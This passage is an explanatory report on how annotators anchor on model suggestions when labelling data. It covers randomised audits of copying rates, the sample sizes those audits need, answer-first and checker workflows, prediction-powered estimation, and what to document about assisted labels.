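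The most relevant result for preference data comes from Li and colleagues, who first trained student models on text written by people. A teacher model then judged pairs of responses, and the students trained on its choices by direct preference optimization, a method that uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47%. Students therefore picked up much less of the teacher's preference from its verdicts than from its full answers. The teacher made every choice in this experiment, so human raters who copied it only some of the time would probably pass on even less of its preference.

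Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar bias without any such training. In 9,312 judgments by four families of open models, each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in that family than from judges in other families, with an average of 6.7 points. The judges may have favoured these answers partly because they were familiar, since they found them easier to predict. If a developer's model drafted verdicts with this bias and raters copied 30% of them, the human labels would shift by about 2 points towards the developer's models. A judge from the same family might then miss the error because it has the same bias.

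### When the raters are the ones who are wrong

So far, the target has been the blind raters' preference h. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but raters can also share a mistake. Anchoring, which can lock in a model's errors, can then correct the labels instead. Suppose only 40% of blind raters choose the true answer because a false one sounds more authoritative. Training on their majority labels would teach the model to give the false answer. If an accurate assistant displays the right verdict and raters copy it 30% of the time, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% choose the true answer and the majority label becomes correct.

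In the fact-checking study, unaided individuals were wrong on about a quarter of the sentences and the AI on about an eighth, so there were many errors the AI could correct. Glickman and Sharot also report that people's judgments improve when they work with an accurate AI.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of labelling preference pairs by how often they matched an earlier set of human labels. Language models working with human curation matched those labels more often than language models alone. Adding examples retrieved for each item improved agreement further, and this combination also did better than human annotation alone. The comparison supports using people and models together, but it does not show how much anything displayed to raters changed their judgments.

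The evidence for the full loop is therefore indirect. The experiments on evidence and verdicts did not use preference pairs, the leakage experiments used no human raters, and the experiment with faces stopped after one turn. None of them showed a model's preferences to human raters, retrained the model on their choices, and compared the result with a model trained on blind choices. Until an experiment does all three, the calculations above are most useful for identifying which quantities a project should measure, above all λ.

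Assistance is easiest to justify when a rater can check it, as with a quotation that contradicts a date in the answer or a test that makes a program fail. When the question is which of two sound answers people like better, the model's verdict only predicts what the rater is about to say, so showing it is hardest to justify there.

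## Measuring how far annotators follow suggestions

A project can measure how often its annotators copy suggestions by running a small experiment where the labelling tool shows the model's suggestion for some decisions and hides it for others. If the project also has trustworthy labels for the same items, it can check whether annotators follow wrong suggestions as readily as correct ones.

### Running the audit

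1. Draw a random sample of items from the project's normal work. A sample of difficult items would give a copying rate that applies only to difficult items.
2. Save the model's suggestion for every sampled item before anyone labels it.
3. For each combination of item and annotator, let the tool choose at random whether to show the suggestion.
4. Keep the guidelines, the screen and the pay the same in both conditions.
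5. Compare every finished label with the saved suggestion, including the labels of people who did not see it.

Randomising each combination of annotator and item stops the careful annotators or the hard items from ending up mostly in one condition. This imbalance is especially likely in small teams. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), three of five experts received suggestions and two never did. A difference between groups this small could just reflect personal style, so the researchers recruited experts whose earlier unassisted labels they already had.

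Annotators who see a model's suggestions for half the items may learn its tendencies and reproduce them on the other half, as the participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments did. The audit would then underestimate copying. A project can check for this by asking a few people who have never seen the model's suggestions to label the same sample.

The tool also has to hide everything that could reveal the suggestion. *Closing the Loop* (2023) tested ChatGPT's explanations as an aid for people labelling sponsored posts on social media. The annotators did not see ChatGPT's label, but its reasoning and the words it highlighted could reveal it. In one group, agreement with ChatGPT rose by more than the researchers would have expected without a bias towards its label. The tool should therefore hide explanations, highlights and confidence colours along with the label, and should not order items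 or menu options in a way that depends on the model's output.

If the tool randomly mixes items with and without suggestions, practice affects both conditions equally. Some tasks need separate blocks because switching would confuse annotators. Half of the annotators should then start with suggestions and half without, as in the video experiment by Gutiérrez and colleagues, so that the project does not mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the suggestions. Practice can also change how much time suggestions save. In that experiment, the saving grew when the researchers left out the first four videos.

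Some projects only compare agreement between annotators with and without assistance. The annotators for *SciPaths* (2026) identified the earlier contributions that a scientific paper depended on. In a pilot, two of them worked without a language model, and the others drafted their own answer before consulting one. Agreement was similar in assisted and unassisted pairs, so the researchers allowed optional assistance. But the assisted annotators could still have followed the suggestions, because they used different models, and people who copy from different models do not necessarily agree more. Comparing each person's first draft with the finished version would have been a more direct test.

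### Calculating the copying rate

Suppose annotators' labels match the model's 82% of the time when they see its suggestions and 55% of the time when they don't. The display could only change the 45% of labels that would not have matched anyway, and it changed 27 points of that 45:

copying rate = (match rate when shown − match rate when hidden) / (1 − match rate when hidden) = (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60

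In the copying model, annotators copy the suggestion with probability λ and otherwise label as they would without it, so the match rate with suggestions is λ + (1 − λ) × the match rate without them.

Economists use the same formula to measure persuasion, for example to estimate how far Fox News changed people's votes. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who do what a message urges, among those who would not have done it otherwise. The formula gives this share exactly only if the message deters nobody who would otherwise have acted. If it deters some people, the result is a lower bound, as *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains. Suppose that, out of 100 decisions, the display produces a match in 30 of the 45 that would not have matched without it, but prevents a match in 3 of the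 55 that would have. The match rate is still 82% and the formula still gives 0.60, but the true persuasion rate is 30/45, or 67%.

The match rates should come from individual labels, because majority votes exaggerate copying. With the majority votes of Schroeder and colleagues (40% when hidden, 81% to 87% when shown), the formula gives a rate between 0.68 and 0.78. If every annotator had been equally likely to choose each of GPT-4's labels, these majorities would correspond to individual match rates of about 45% and 68% to 73%, and to a copying rate between about 0.42 and 0.51. (The real calculation is messier, since some labels are more obvious than others.)

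A high copying rate may be harmless if annotators mostly follow correct suggestions or if the model is more accurate than they are. The project should therefore calculate the rate separately for correct and wrong suggestions, using labels from experts who did not see the suggestions. It can do the same for omissions. Suppose the model misses some names, and annotators overlook 10% of those names when they work from scratch and 40% when they work from the model's draft. The copying rate for omissions is then (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33.

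Guo and colleagues separate the accuracy people lose by following a model too often or too rarely from the accuracy they lose by following it on the wrong items. For example, annotators' blind labels might differ from the model's on 100 items, with the model right on 60 and the annotators right on the other 40. Careful reading would reveal which. If the annotators follow the model on 50 items picked at random, they get 50 right. If they followed it on 50 items it had labelled correctly, they would get 90 right, and if they followed it on all 60, they would get all 100. They lose 40 correct labels by following the model on the wrong items and another 10 by following it too rarely. Telling these annotators to trust the model less would make their labels worse unless they also learned to recognise its mistakes.

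### How many labels the audit needs

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of labels in each condition, and p₁ and p₂ are the two match rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a rise from 55% to 65%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2275) / 0.01, or about 373 labels per condition. Heavy copying is much easier to detect than light copying:

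| Match rate when hidden | Match rate when shown | Copying rate | Labels per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59.5% | 0.10 | 1,894 |
| 55% | 65% | 0.22 | 373 |
| 55% | 82% | 0.60 | 43 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.11 | 197 |

The last row is typical of wrong suggestions, which blind annotators seldom match. If one suggestion in five is wrong, the project needs about 985 labels per condition to get 197 on items with wrong suggestions.

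These figures assume that every label is independent, but labels from the same annotator tend to resemble each other. If each annotator works in only one condition, the project has to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of labels per annotator and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which measures this resemblance. With 20 labels per annotator and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and 373 labels become 728.

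The multiplier falls below 1 if every annotator divides their work equally between the conditions, because personal habits then cancel out. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, showed this for medical trials run in several centres, where the multiplier becomes 1 − ICC. Treating annotators as centres reduces 373 labels to 355. This reduction is unreliable because the calculation assumes that the treatment works equally well in every centre, but some annotators follow suggestions much more than others.

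Labels of the same item resemble each other too. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that most formulas do not cover studies that sample both people and items. A project can allow for both kinds of resemblance in its analysis by resampling. It draws new sets of annotators and items at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the copying rate. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates give an interval for the copying rate.

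Ignoring who made each label can make weak evidence look strong. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used real ratings to simulate comparisons between two models. With 5,000 ratings of chatbot conversations, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when raters' identities across conversations were ignored and 0.045 when they were taken into account. With ratings of toxic comments, taking identities into account raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The audit should therefore store an identifier for each annotator.

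### What other methods measure and miss

A project can plant wrong suggestions among the real ones and count how often annotators accept them. Because the project already knows the right answers, it does not need an expert panel, and 100 decisions on planted suggestions are enough to estimate the acceptance rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. But some annotators would have made the same mistakes unprompted, so others should label the same items without the planted suggestions.

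The planted errors also have to be realistic. Random wrong labels may be too easy to reject, as they seem to have been for GPT-4.1 in the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues. The best source is the model's own past mistakes, including names it failed to mark. The project should plant only a few errors, because many would make annotators more suspicious than usual. It must also remove the planted errors from the finished data.

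On items where two models disagree, the tool can show some annotators model A's label and others model B's. If annotators copy the suggestion with probability λ and otherwise choose as they would unprompted, picking A's label with probability a, then those who see A's label choose it with probability λ + (1 − λ)a. Those who see B's label choose A's with probability (1 − λ)a. The difference is λ, so the project can estimate the copying rate without any blind labels. For example, if 64% choose A's label when they see it and 24% choose it when they see B's, the copying rate is 0.40.

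This method cannot detect copying on items where both models suggest the same label. That gap is serious, judging by the parsing experiment of Berzak and colleagues. They counted the cases where a reviewer approved a parser's link between two words but the human answer key had a different one. Both parsers had proposed the link in 424 cases, Turbo alone in 122, and RBG alone in 109. Comparing the two parsers could not have shown how many of the shared links reviewers approved only because they saw them.

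**Blind relabelling after a delay.** Annotators can label the same items again later without the suggestions. If they remember their first labels, they will seem less influenced than they were, which is the main problem with the pathologists' relabelling in *Digital Registrar*. People are also inconsistent without any suggestion. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If a third of a project's preference labels changed on relabelling, that alone would therefore not show that the suggestions had influenced annotators. The project would also need to relabel some items first labelled without suggestions and check whether those labels changed less.

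If annotators answer before they see the suggestion, the project can calculate two rates described in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024): how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice, and how often people with a correct first answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Twenty of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used this kind of step-by-step procedure. But annotators who correct a draft may never form a first answer, so these rates could understate copying in ordinary pre-annotation.

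Edit logs take little effort to collect because most tools already keep them. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) used them to check whether student annotators accepted more suggestions over time, which could mean they were becoming too trusting. The students changed many labels, and the researchers concluded that they were not especially prone to accepting the model's errors. But a log does not show whether someone accepted a label because it was right or just because it was suggested. Acceptance can also rise because the model has improved or the annotators have learned the guidelines, so a rising rate is a good reason to run an audit but cannot replace one.

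Very short response times can identify annotators who approve long texts without reading them, but they are much less useful for finding individual errors. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on tables with correct ones. They also averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. The fastest annotators accepted the most wrong suggestions overall, but rechecking the fastest decisions would have caught few extra mistakes.

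### Randomising verdicts in preference data

A project can measure how far a displayed verdict moves preference raters, even when there may be no right answer. For each pair of responses, the tool shows some raters "A is better", some "B is better" and some no verdict. It also randomises which response appears on the left, so that a habit of choosing the left one does not affect the result. The copying rate is the share of raters choosing A when the verdict favours A, minus the share choosing A when it favours B. If these shares are 71% and 41%, the rate is 0.30. A rater who answers "about the same" counts as not choosing A.

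The group that sees no verdict shows what raters prefer on their own. If raters copy both verdicts equally often, about 59% of this group (0.41/0.70) should choose A. A different figure would mean that one verdict influences raters more than the other, perhaps because it sounds more plausible.

Showing raters random verdicts deceives them unless they are told that some verdicts may be arbitrary. The choices they make after seeing random verdicts should stay out of the training data. A more honest version of the test shows real verdicts from two models that disagree. A simpler version shows or hides one model's real verdict and uses the original formula.

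*LLMAdBench* (2026) is a good template for the last version, although its label was not a verdict. People chose between chatbot answers with different ad placements, using the same interface and the same pairs with and without a label. The researchers also checked whether random halves of the judgments gave similar preferences, and found a reliability of 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. These figures show that the average preference in each condition is stable, but they do not show that the two conditions agree, because a verdict that pushed every rater in the same direction would also give stable results.

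Asking raters to confirm their recorded choices would not reveal the problem either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers had swapped their preferences. Reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change in standard evaluation metrics, so an auditor using only those metrics would also have missed the problem.

### A worked audit

A fictional company sorts customer emails into eight categories, and annotators correct a model's suggestions. For an audit, the company samples 400 emails and has 20 annotators label 80 each, half with suggestions and half without. Each email gets two labels made with suggestions and two without, for a total of 1,600 labels. A panel of experts who have not seen the suggestions also labels the 400 emails and finds that the model was right on 320 and wrong on 80.

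| | Correct suggestions | Wrong suggestions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per condition | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Match rate when hidden | 75% | 10% | 62% |
| Match rate when shown | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| Copying rate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy when hidden | 75% | 70% | 74% |
| Accuracy when shown | 95% | 35% | 83% |

The annotators copy about two thirds of the suggestions, but their labels are 9 percentage points more accurate as a result. If the labels were independent, the 95% interval for this gain would run from about 5 to 13 points. Suppose resampling the annotators and emails widens it to between 3 and 15 points. The whole interval is still above zero, so the company keeps showing suggestions for everyday sorting.

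However, the company stops using the corrected labels to test the model. The model scores 87% against labels from people who saw its suggestions, but only 80% against the experts' labels. With suggestions, 88 of the annotators' 136 errors also repeat the model's mistake, compared with 16 of 208 without suggestions. The company therefore has annotators label the test set without seeing suggestions, and experts settle the disagreements.

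The company can also use the table to decide when to hide suggestions. Showing them raises accuracy by 20 points when they are correct and lowers it by 35 points when they are wrong, so they help only if fewer than 20/55, or about 36%, are wrong. The model suggested "legal threat" for 30 of the emails and was wrong on 15. If annotators copy these suggestions as often as the others, showing them lowers accuracy by 0.5 × 35 − 0.5 × 20 = 7.5 points. Thirty emails are too few for a precise estimate, but a missed legal threat is expensive, so the company hides the suggestion whenever the model suggests that category.

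## Choosing a workflow that limits anchoring

Hiding the model's suggestions protects labels best against anchoring, and a written warning probably protects them least. Many projects need something in between, because good suggestions save time and prevent mistakes.

### Labelling without suggestions

The main drawback of working blind is that it takes longer. If an item takes 60 seconds from scratch and 40 seconds with a draft, labelling 10,000 items blind takes about 56 hours longer than correcting drafts. Labelling only a random 1,000 of them blind adds less than 6 hours, and those 1,000 labels can serve as a test set.

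Annotators who work without help also miss things. *WhoSaidIt* describes how the language-learning company Duolingo relabelled short texts for what they reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. The original annotators, who had worked through large batches, seldom applied a label wrongly (precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels), but they often missed about half of the texts that deserved a label (recall of about 0.5). These figures exaggerate the problem, because the sample contained extra cases where a model disagreed with the original labels, and Duolingo had since changed the labelling rules.

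A model can also influence annotators who never see its labels. Duolingo's team asked GPT-4o to find patterns in the old annotations, and experts used its summaries when they rewrote the guidelines. Annotators who follow those guidelines may adopt some of the model's distinctions.

### Answering before the model's label appears

In an answer-first workflow, the annotator commits to a label before the tool shows the model's label, and can then revise their own. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing because it makes people think about an item before they can accept advice.

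Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 crowdworkers, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal. A simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals. Some people had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Others saw the suggestion at once or had no AI. The share of correct answers was:

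| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, it lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which nearly offset the gain when the AI was wrong. If both effects stayed the same with a model that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a delay.

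Professionals who answer before seeing the model's output may hardly use it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after answering. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its output with the image marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's.

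Answering before seeing the AI's output protected the radiologists from some of its mistakes. On findings with fairly clear criteria, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its output at once. But the AI's overall accuracy (94%) was higher than either group's (90% and 91%), so ignoring it also led to mistakes. Answering first did not measurably lengthen the work, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a considerable delay.

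Some people give up correct first answers too easily. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged the guilt of fictional defendants from witness statements. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who answered before seeing its assessment were correct. After seeing it, only 43% of the same group were correct, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment before answering.

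Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In their study, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings while the AI's accuracy fell in steps from 90% to 0%. Answering before seeing the AI's label did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where every AI label was wrong, the answer-first group finished with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the label first. The answer-first group's unaided answers had not become less accurate, so the loss came from revising them after seeing the AI's label.

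The veterinary radiologists probably kept to their own answers because they had a median of nine years' experience in the same work. Many of Schlicker's participants were still in training, and the researchers had told all of them that the AI was 96% accurate. The interface may also have mattered, since the radiologists could leave their answers as they were, whereas the physicians had to classify every recording a second time. A tool that keeps the first answer unless the annotator changes it should therefore reduce careless revisions. Giving annotators time for the second look also helps. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's advice about as much weight as their own baseline assessment, and they anchored more strongly under time pressure.

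Revisions can also look more useful than they are. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students label 50 knee X-rays with and without an AI, in sessions 28 days apart. In the AI session, the students answered before seeing the AI's label, and these first answers were as accurate as those in the session without AI (60.4% in both). Seeing the label then led them to correct 184 wrong answers and change 59 right answers to wrong ones.

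Those counts use labels from the same public collection that supplied the AI's training labels. A panel of radiologists relabelled the images and found 23 of them too ambiguous for a yes-or-no answer. On the other 27, the students changed 61 wrong answers to right ones and 40 right answers to wrong ones. Most of the apparent benefit came from the ambiguous images, where seeing the AI's output had moved students towards the collection's labels. The panel's members often disagreed with each other, so their labels are also uncertain. Still, a project should judge revisions against blind labels from people who had no part in training the model.

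Evidence on other forcing designs is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A design focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without adding mental effort, although users thought a different design was more helpful.

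Answer-first workflows suit short items. With a long document, the annotator does all the work before the draft appears, so the draft saves no time, though it can still improve the labels. The tool should store the annotator's answers from before and after seeing the draft, because the first may be better.

### Using the model as a checker

A project can compare annotators' blind labels with the model's and send disagreements to another person, instead of asking annotators to reconsider their own labels. Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calls one version a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second human decides only if the first human and the AI disagree. This method beat showing the AI's advice to one person in all ten datasets tested, from medical diagnosis to spotting misinformation, because people were not good enough at telling good advice from bad.

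A calculation shows why the method can work even with a poor model. Suppose a task has two possible answers, each person working blind is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent:

| Accuracy of the model | One person copies half the suggestions | A second person settles disagreements | Human labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 83% | 1.44 |
| 95% | 88% | 94% | 1.23 |

The weak model does little harm here because its errors only trigger a second human judgment. But disputed items tend to be difficult. If the second person is right on only 60% of them, accuracy falls to 74% with the weak model and 90% with the strong one. With the weak model, keeping the first person's labels would then give higher accuracy. The second person should label the item without knowing which answer came from the model.

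Settling disagreements can take a lot of work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists. This change halved the number of independent readings and kept cancer detection at about the same level, but 38% more cases needed arbitration.

The checker also cannot find mistakes that it shares with the annotator. Suppose an annotator and a model each get 10 items in 100 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong in the same way. They disagree on 10 items, and even if a reviewer labels all 10 correctly, the 5 shared errors remain. The model then scores 95% against the finished labels, although its true accuracy is 90%. A project that uses these labels for testing should have people relabel a random sample of the agreed items as well.

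Duolingo used a model in this way to choose texts for relabelling, with about two disagreements for every agreement. Annotators relabelled the texts without seeing the model's output, and a senior expert then reviewed some of the remaining disagreements. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it, which limited the model's influence in doubtful cases. *WhoSaidIt* shows that this workflow is practical, but not how much anchoring it prevents, because it did not compare the workflow with ordinary correction of drafts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) extends the idea to guidelines, using disagreement between several models to decide where experts should help revise them.

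### Showing suggestions only where the model is reliable

A project can show suggestions only for the categories or confidence levels where a blind sample shows that the model does well. Suppose 60% of the items fall in a reliable group where the model is right 97% of the time, and it is right 70% of the time on the rest. Annotators are right 85% of the time on their own and copy half of the suggestions they see. Showing every suggestion gives 85.6% accuracy, hardly better than the 85% without suggestions, while showing them only for the reliable group gives 88.6%.

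Annotators may soon notice that the displayed suggestions are almost always right. If they start copying 90% of them, accuracy rises to 91.5%. But if the model's accuracy on the reliable group then drops to 70%, perhaps because a new kind of item arrives, overall accuracy falls to about 77%.

The project cannot rely on annotators to notice such a drop. In the study by Schlicker and colleagues, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, even though its accuracy had fallen from 90% to zero. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 reported a decline. The project therefore has to keep collecting blind labels within the reliable group. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which experts review a language model's low-confidence decisions and a random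 sample of the rest.

There is little direct evidence for selective display. The case for it rests on calculating how many wrong suggestions annotators would copy, but the actual benefit depends on how they react to seeing suggestions for some items and not others, which each project would have to measure for itself.

### Warning and training annotators

Telling annotators about anchoring costs almost nothing, but it seems to do little. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, asked six analysts to mark which of 13 topics appeared in each part of 12 school improvement plans. Every analyst worked on some plans without suggestions, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical because of anchoring:

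| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Kappa between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

In the copying model, the warning lowered the copying rate only from about 0.41 to 0.37. The study had six analysts, too few to rule out a somewhat larger benefit. All six worked through the conditions in the same order, so practice may explain why they were fastest at the end. They also saw the warning only after they had used suggestions without it.

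The warning showed no benefit at an earlier stage either, when separate pairs of analysts drew up lists of topics. Seven of the warned pair's 11 topics overlapped with the model's list, compared with 3 of 8 for the pair that saw suggestions without a warning and 4 of 15 for the unaided pair. Discussion among all six analysts did more to add topics the model had missed. Five of the 13 topics on their final list, including attendance, were not on the model's.

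One reason why warnings fail may be that people do not notice the influence. In an experiment with 278 people, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, presented AI summaries of product reviews either before or after the reviews themselves. The summaries affected opinions more when they came first, and participants often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) argues that self-awareness is not enough for mental health experts who advise courts either, and recommends a procedure that controls the order in which they see information. (Warnings to language-model judges have had similarly mixed results.)

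Training might work better than a warning if annotators practise on the model's real errors and see which ones they missed. Akter and colleagues tested only an instruction, so their results are not evidence against such training. But practice on known errors teaches annotators only about those errors, and they would have to repeat it whenever the model changes.

### Estimating a share without correcting every label

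Sometimes a project only needs to know how common a label is, such as the share of comments that are toxic. It can then keep human labels blind on a random sample, let the model label everything, and use the sample to correct the model's total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. For a share, the estimate is

M − (m − b),

where M is the share of the remaining items to which the model gives the label, m is the share of the blind sample to which the model gives it, and b is the share of that sample to which the annotators give it. The bracket measures how far the model overcounts.

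Take 10,000 comments, of which a random 500 get blind labels:

| | Model: toxic | Model: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: toxic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Annotator: not toxic | 35 | 365 | 400 |
| Total | 125 | 375 | 500 |

The model labels 25% of the sample toxic and the annotators label 20%, so the model overcounts by 5 percentage points. If it labels 24% of the other 9,500 comments toxic, the corrected estimate is 24 − 5 = 19%.

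The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N).

Here n is 500 and N is 9,500. V₂ is the variance of the model's labels on the 9,500 comments, 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182. V₁ is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the annotator's, counting toxic as 1 and not toxic as 0. The difference is 1 for 35 comments, −1 for 10 and 0 for the rest, so V₁ is 45/500 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The margin comes to 2.7 points:

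| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 24.0% | 23.1% to 24.9% |
| 500 blind labels alone | 20.0% | 16.5% to 23.5% |
| Both combined | 19.0% | 16.3% to 21.7% |
| Both combined, with a weight of 0.66 | 19.3% | 17.0% to 21.7% |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval reflects only chance error, not the overcounting. The combined estimate is about as precise as one from 824 blind labels.

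A poor model can make the combined interval wider than blind labels alone would. If the model and annotators had disagreed on 100 of the 500 comments, 50 in each direction, V₁ would be 0.20, compared with a variance of 0.16 for the annotators' labels. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels a weight w, so the estimate becomes b + w(M − m). A weight of 0 uses only the blind labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. The best weight is the covariance of the two sets of labels divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the model's labels. In the original example, this weight is 0.66, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,077 blind labels.

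The method fails if the annotators in the sample can see the model's labels. If they copied half of those labels, the 45 disagreements would fall to about 22 and the measured overcount to 2.5 points. The estimate would be 21.5%, with an interval from 19.5% to 23.5%. Anchoring would push the estimate towards the model's count and make it look more precise.

The sample has to be random, and the model must not have learned from it. If the project has no other labels for training, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a variant that trains the model on parts of the sample and tests it on the parts left out. None of these methods corrects individual labels, so they cannot replace annotation for training data. They estimate what blind annotators would say, including any mistakes those annotators share.

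### Matching the workflow to the use

The best workflow depends on what the labels are for and whether an annotator can check the answer against the item, as with a figure in a table, or has to interpret it, as with the tone of a remark:

| Use of the labels | Checkable question | Subjective question |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Show suggestions where the model beats blind annotators, and keep a random blind sample | Label blind, or answer first and keep both answers |
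| Test data | Label blind, then have a second blind person settle disagreements and check some agreed items | Collect several blind labels per item and keep them all |
| Estimating a share | Combine a random blind sample with the model's labels | Do the same, and describe the result as these annotators' view |
| Preference data | Show evidence such as quotations, but no verdict | Show no suggestions |

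Test data need the strictest protection from anchoring. Labelling them blind adds little to the total cost because test sets are usually small. More anchoring is acceptable in training data if the randomised audit shows that suggestions improve accuracy.

Many preference tasks mix factual questions, such as whether a chatbot's answer contains a false date, with questions of taste, such as whether it is pleasant to read. The project team can ask these separately and show evidence only beside the factual ones.

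If specialists are too expensive to label everything blind, they should label the random sample before the items that the model finds difficult.

### Documenting assisted labels

To let later users judge how far suggestions shaped the labels, a dataset's documentation should state:

- which model made the suggestions, including its version, its prompt and any training on earlier labels from the project
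- which annotators, reviewers and adjudicators saw the suggestions, for which items, and whether the people who labelled blind had worked with them before
- how the tool showed them, for example already filled in, as a ranked list or after a first answer, and whether it also showed confidence scores or explanations
- how the project chose the blind subset, and how many items and people it covered
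- how often blind annotators agreed with each other, with assisted annotators and with the model on that subset
- whether a model helped to write the guidelines or choose items for review.

The data file should also record, for each label, the suggestion, whether it was visible, and the annotator's first and final answers. A later user can then test a model on the blind labels alone or leave out labels that a particular model influenced.

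*WhoSaidIt* covers much of this. It names the model that helped with the guidelines, describes the stages the data passed through, and warns that the relabelled texts are not a representative sample. But it could not report how well blind annotators agreed, because each language had only one main annotator.

The fictional company that sorts customer emails would need only a short statement: "Annotators saw one model's suggestion for every email except those the model marked as legal threats. On 400 random emails, annotators' labels matched the model's 62% of the time without suggestions and 87% with them. Annotators labelled the test set blind, and experts settled disagreements." The company would add the model's version, a screenshot of what annotators saw and the agreement between blind annotators.
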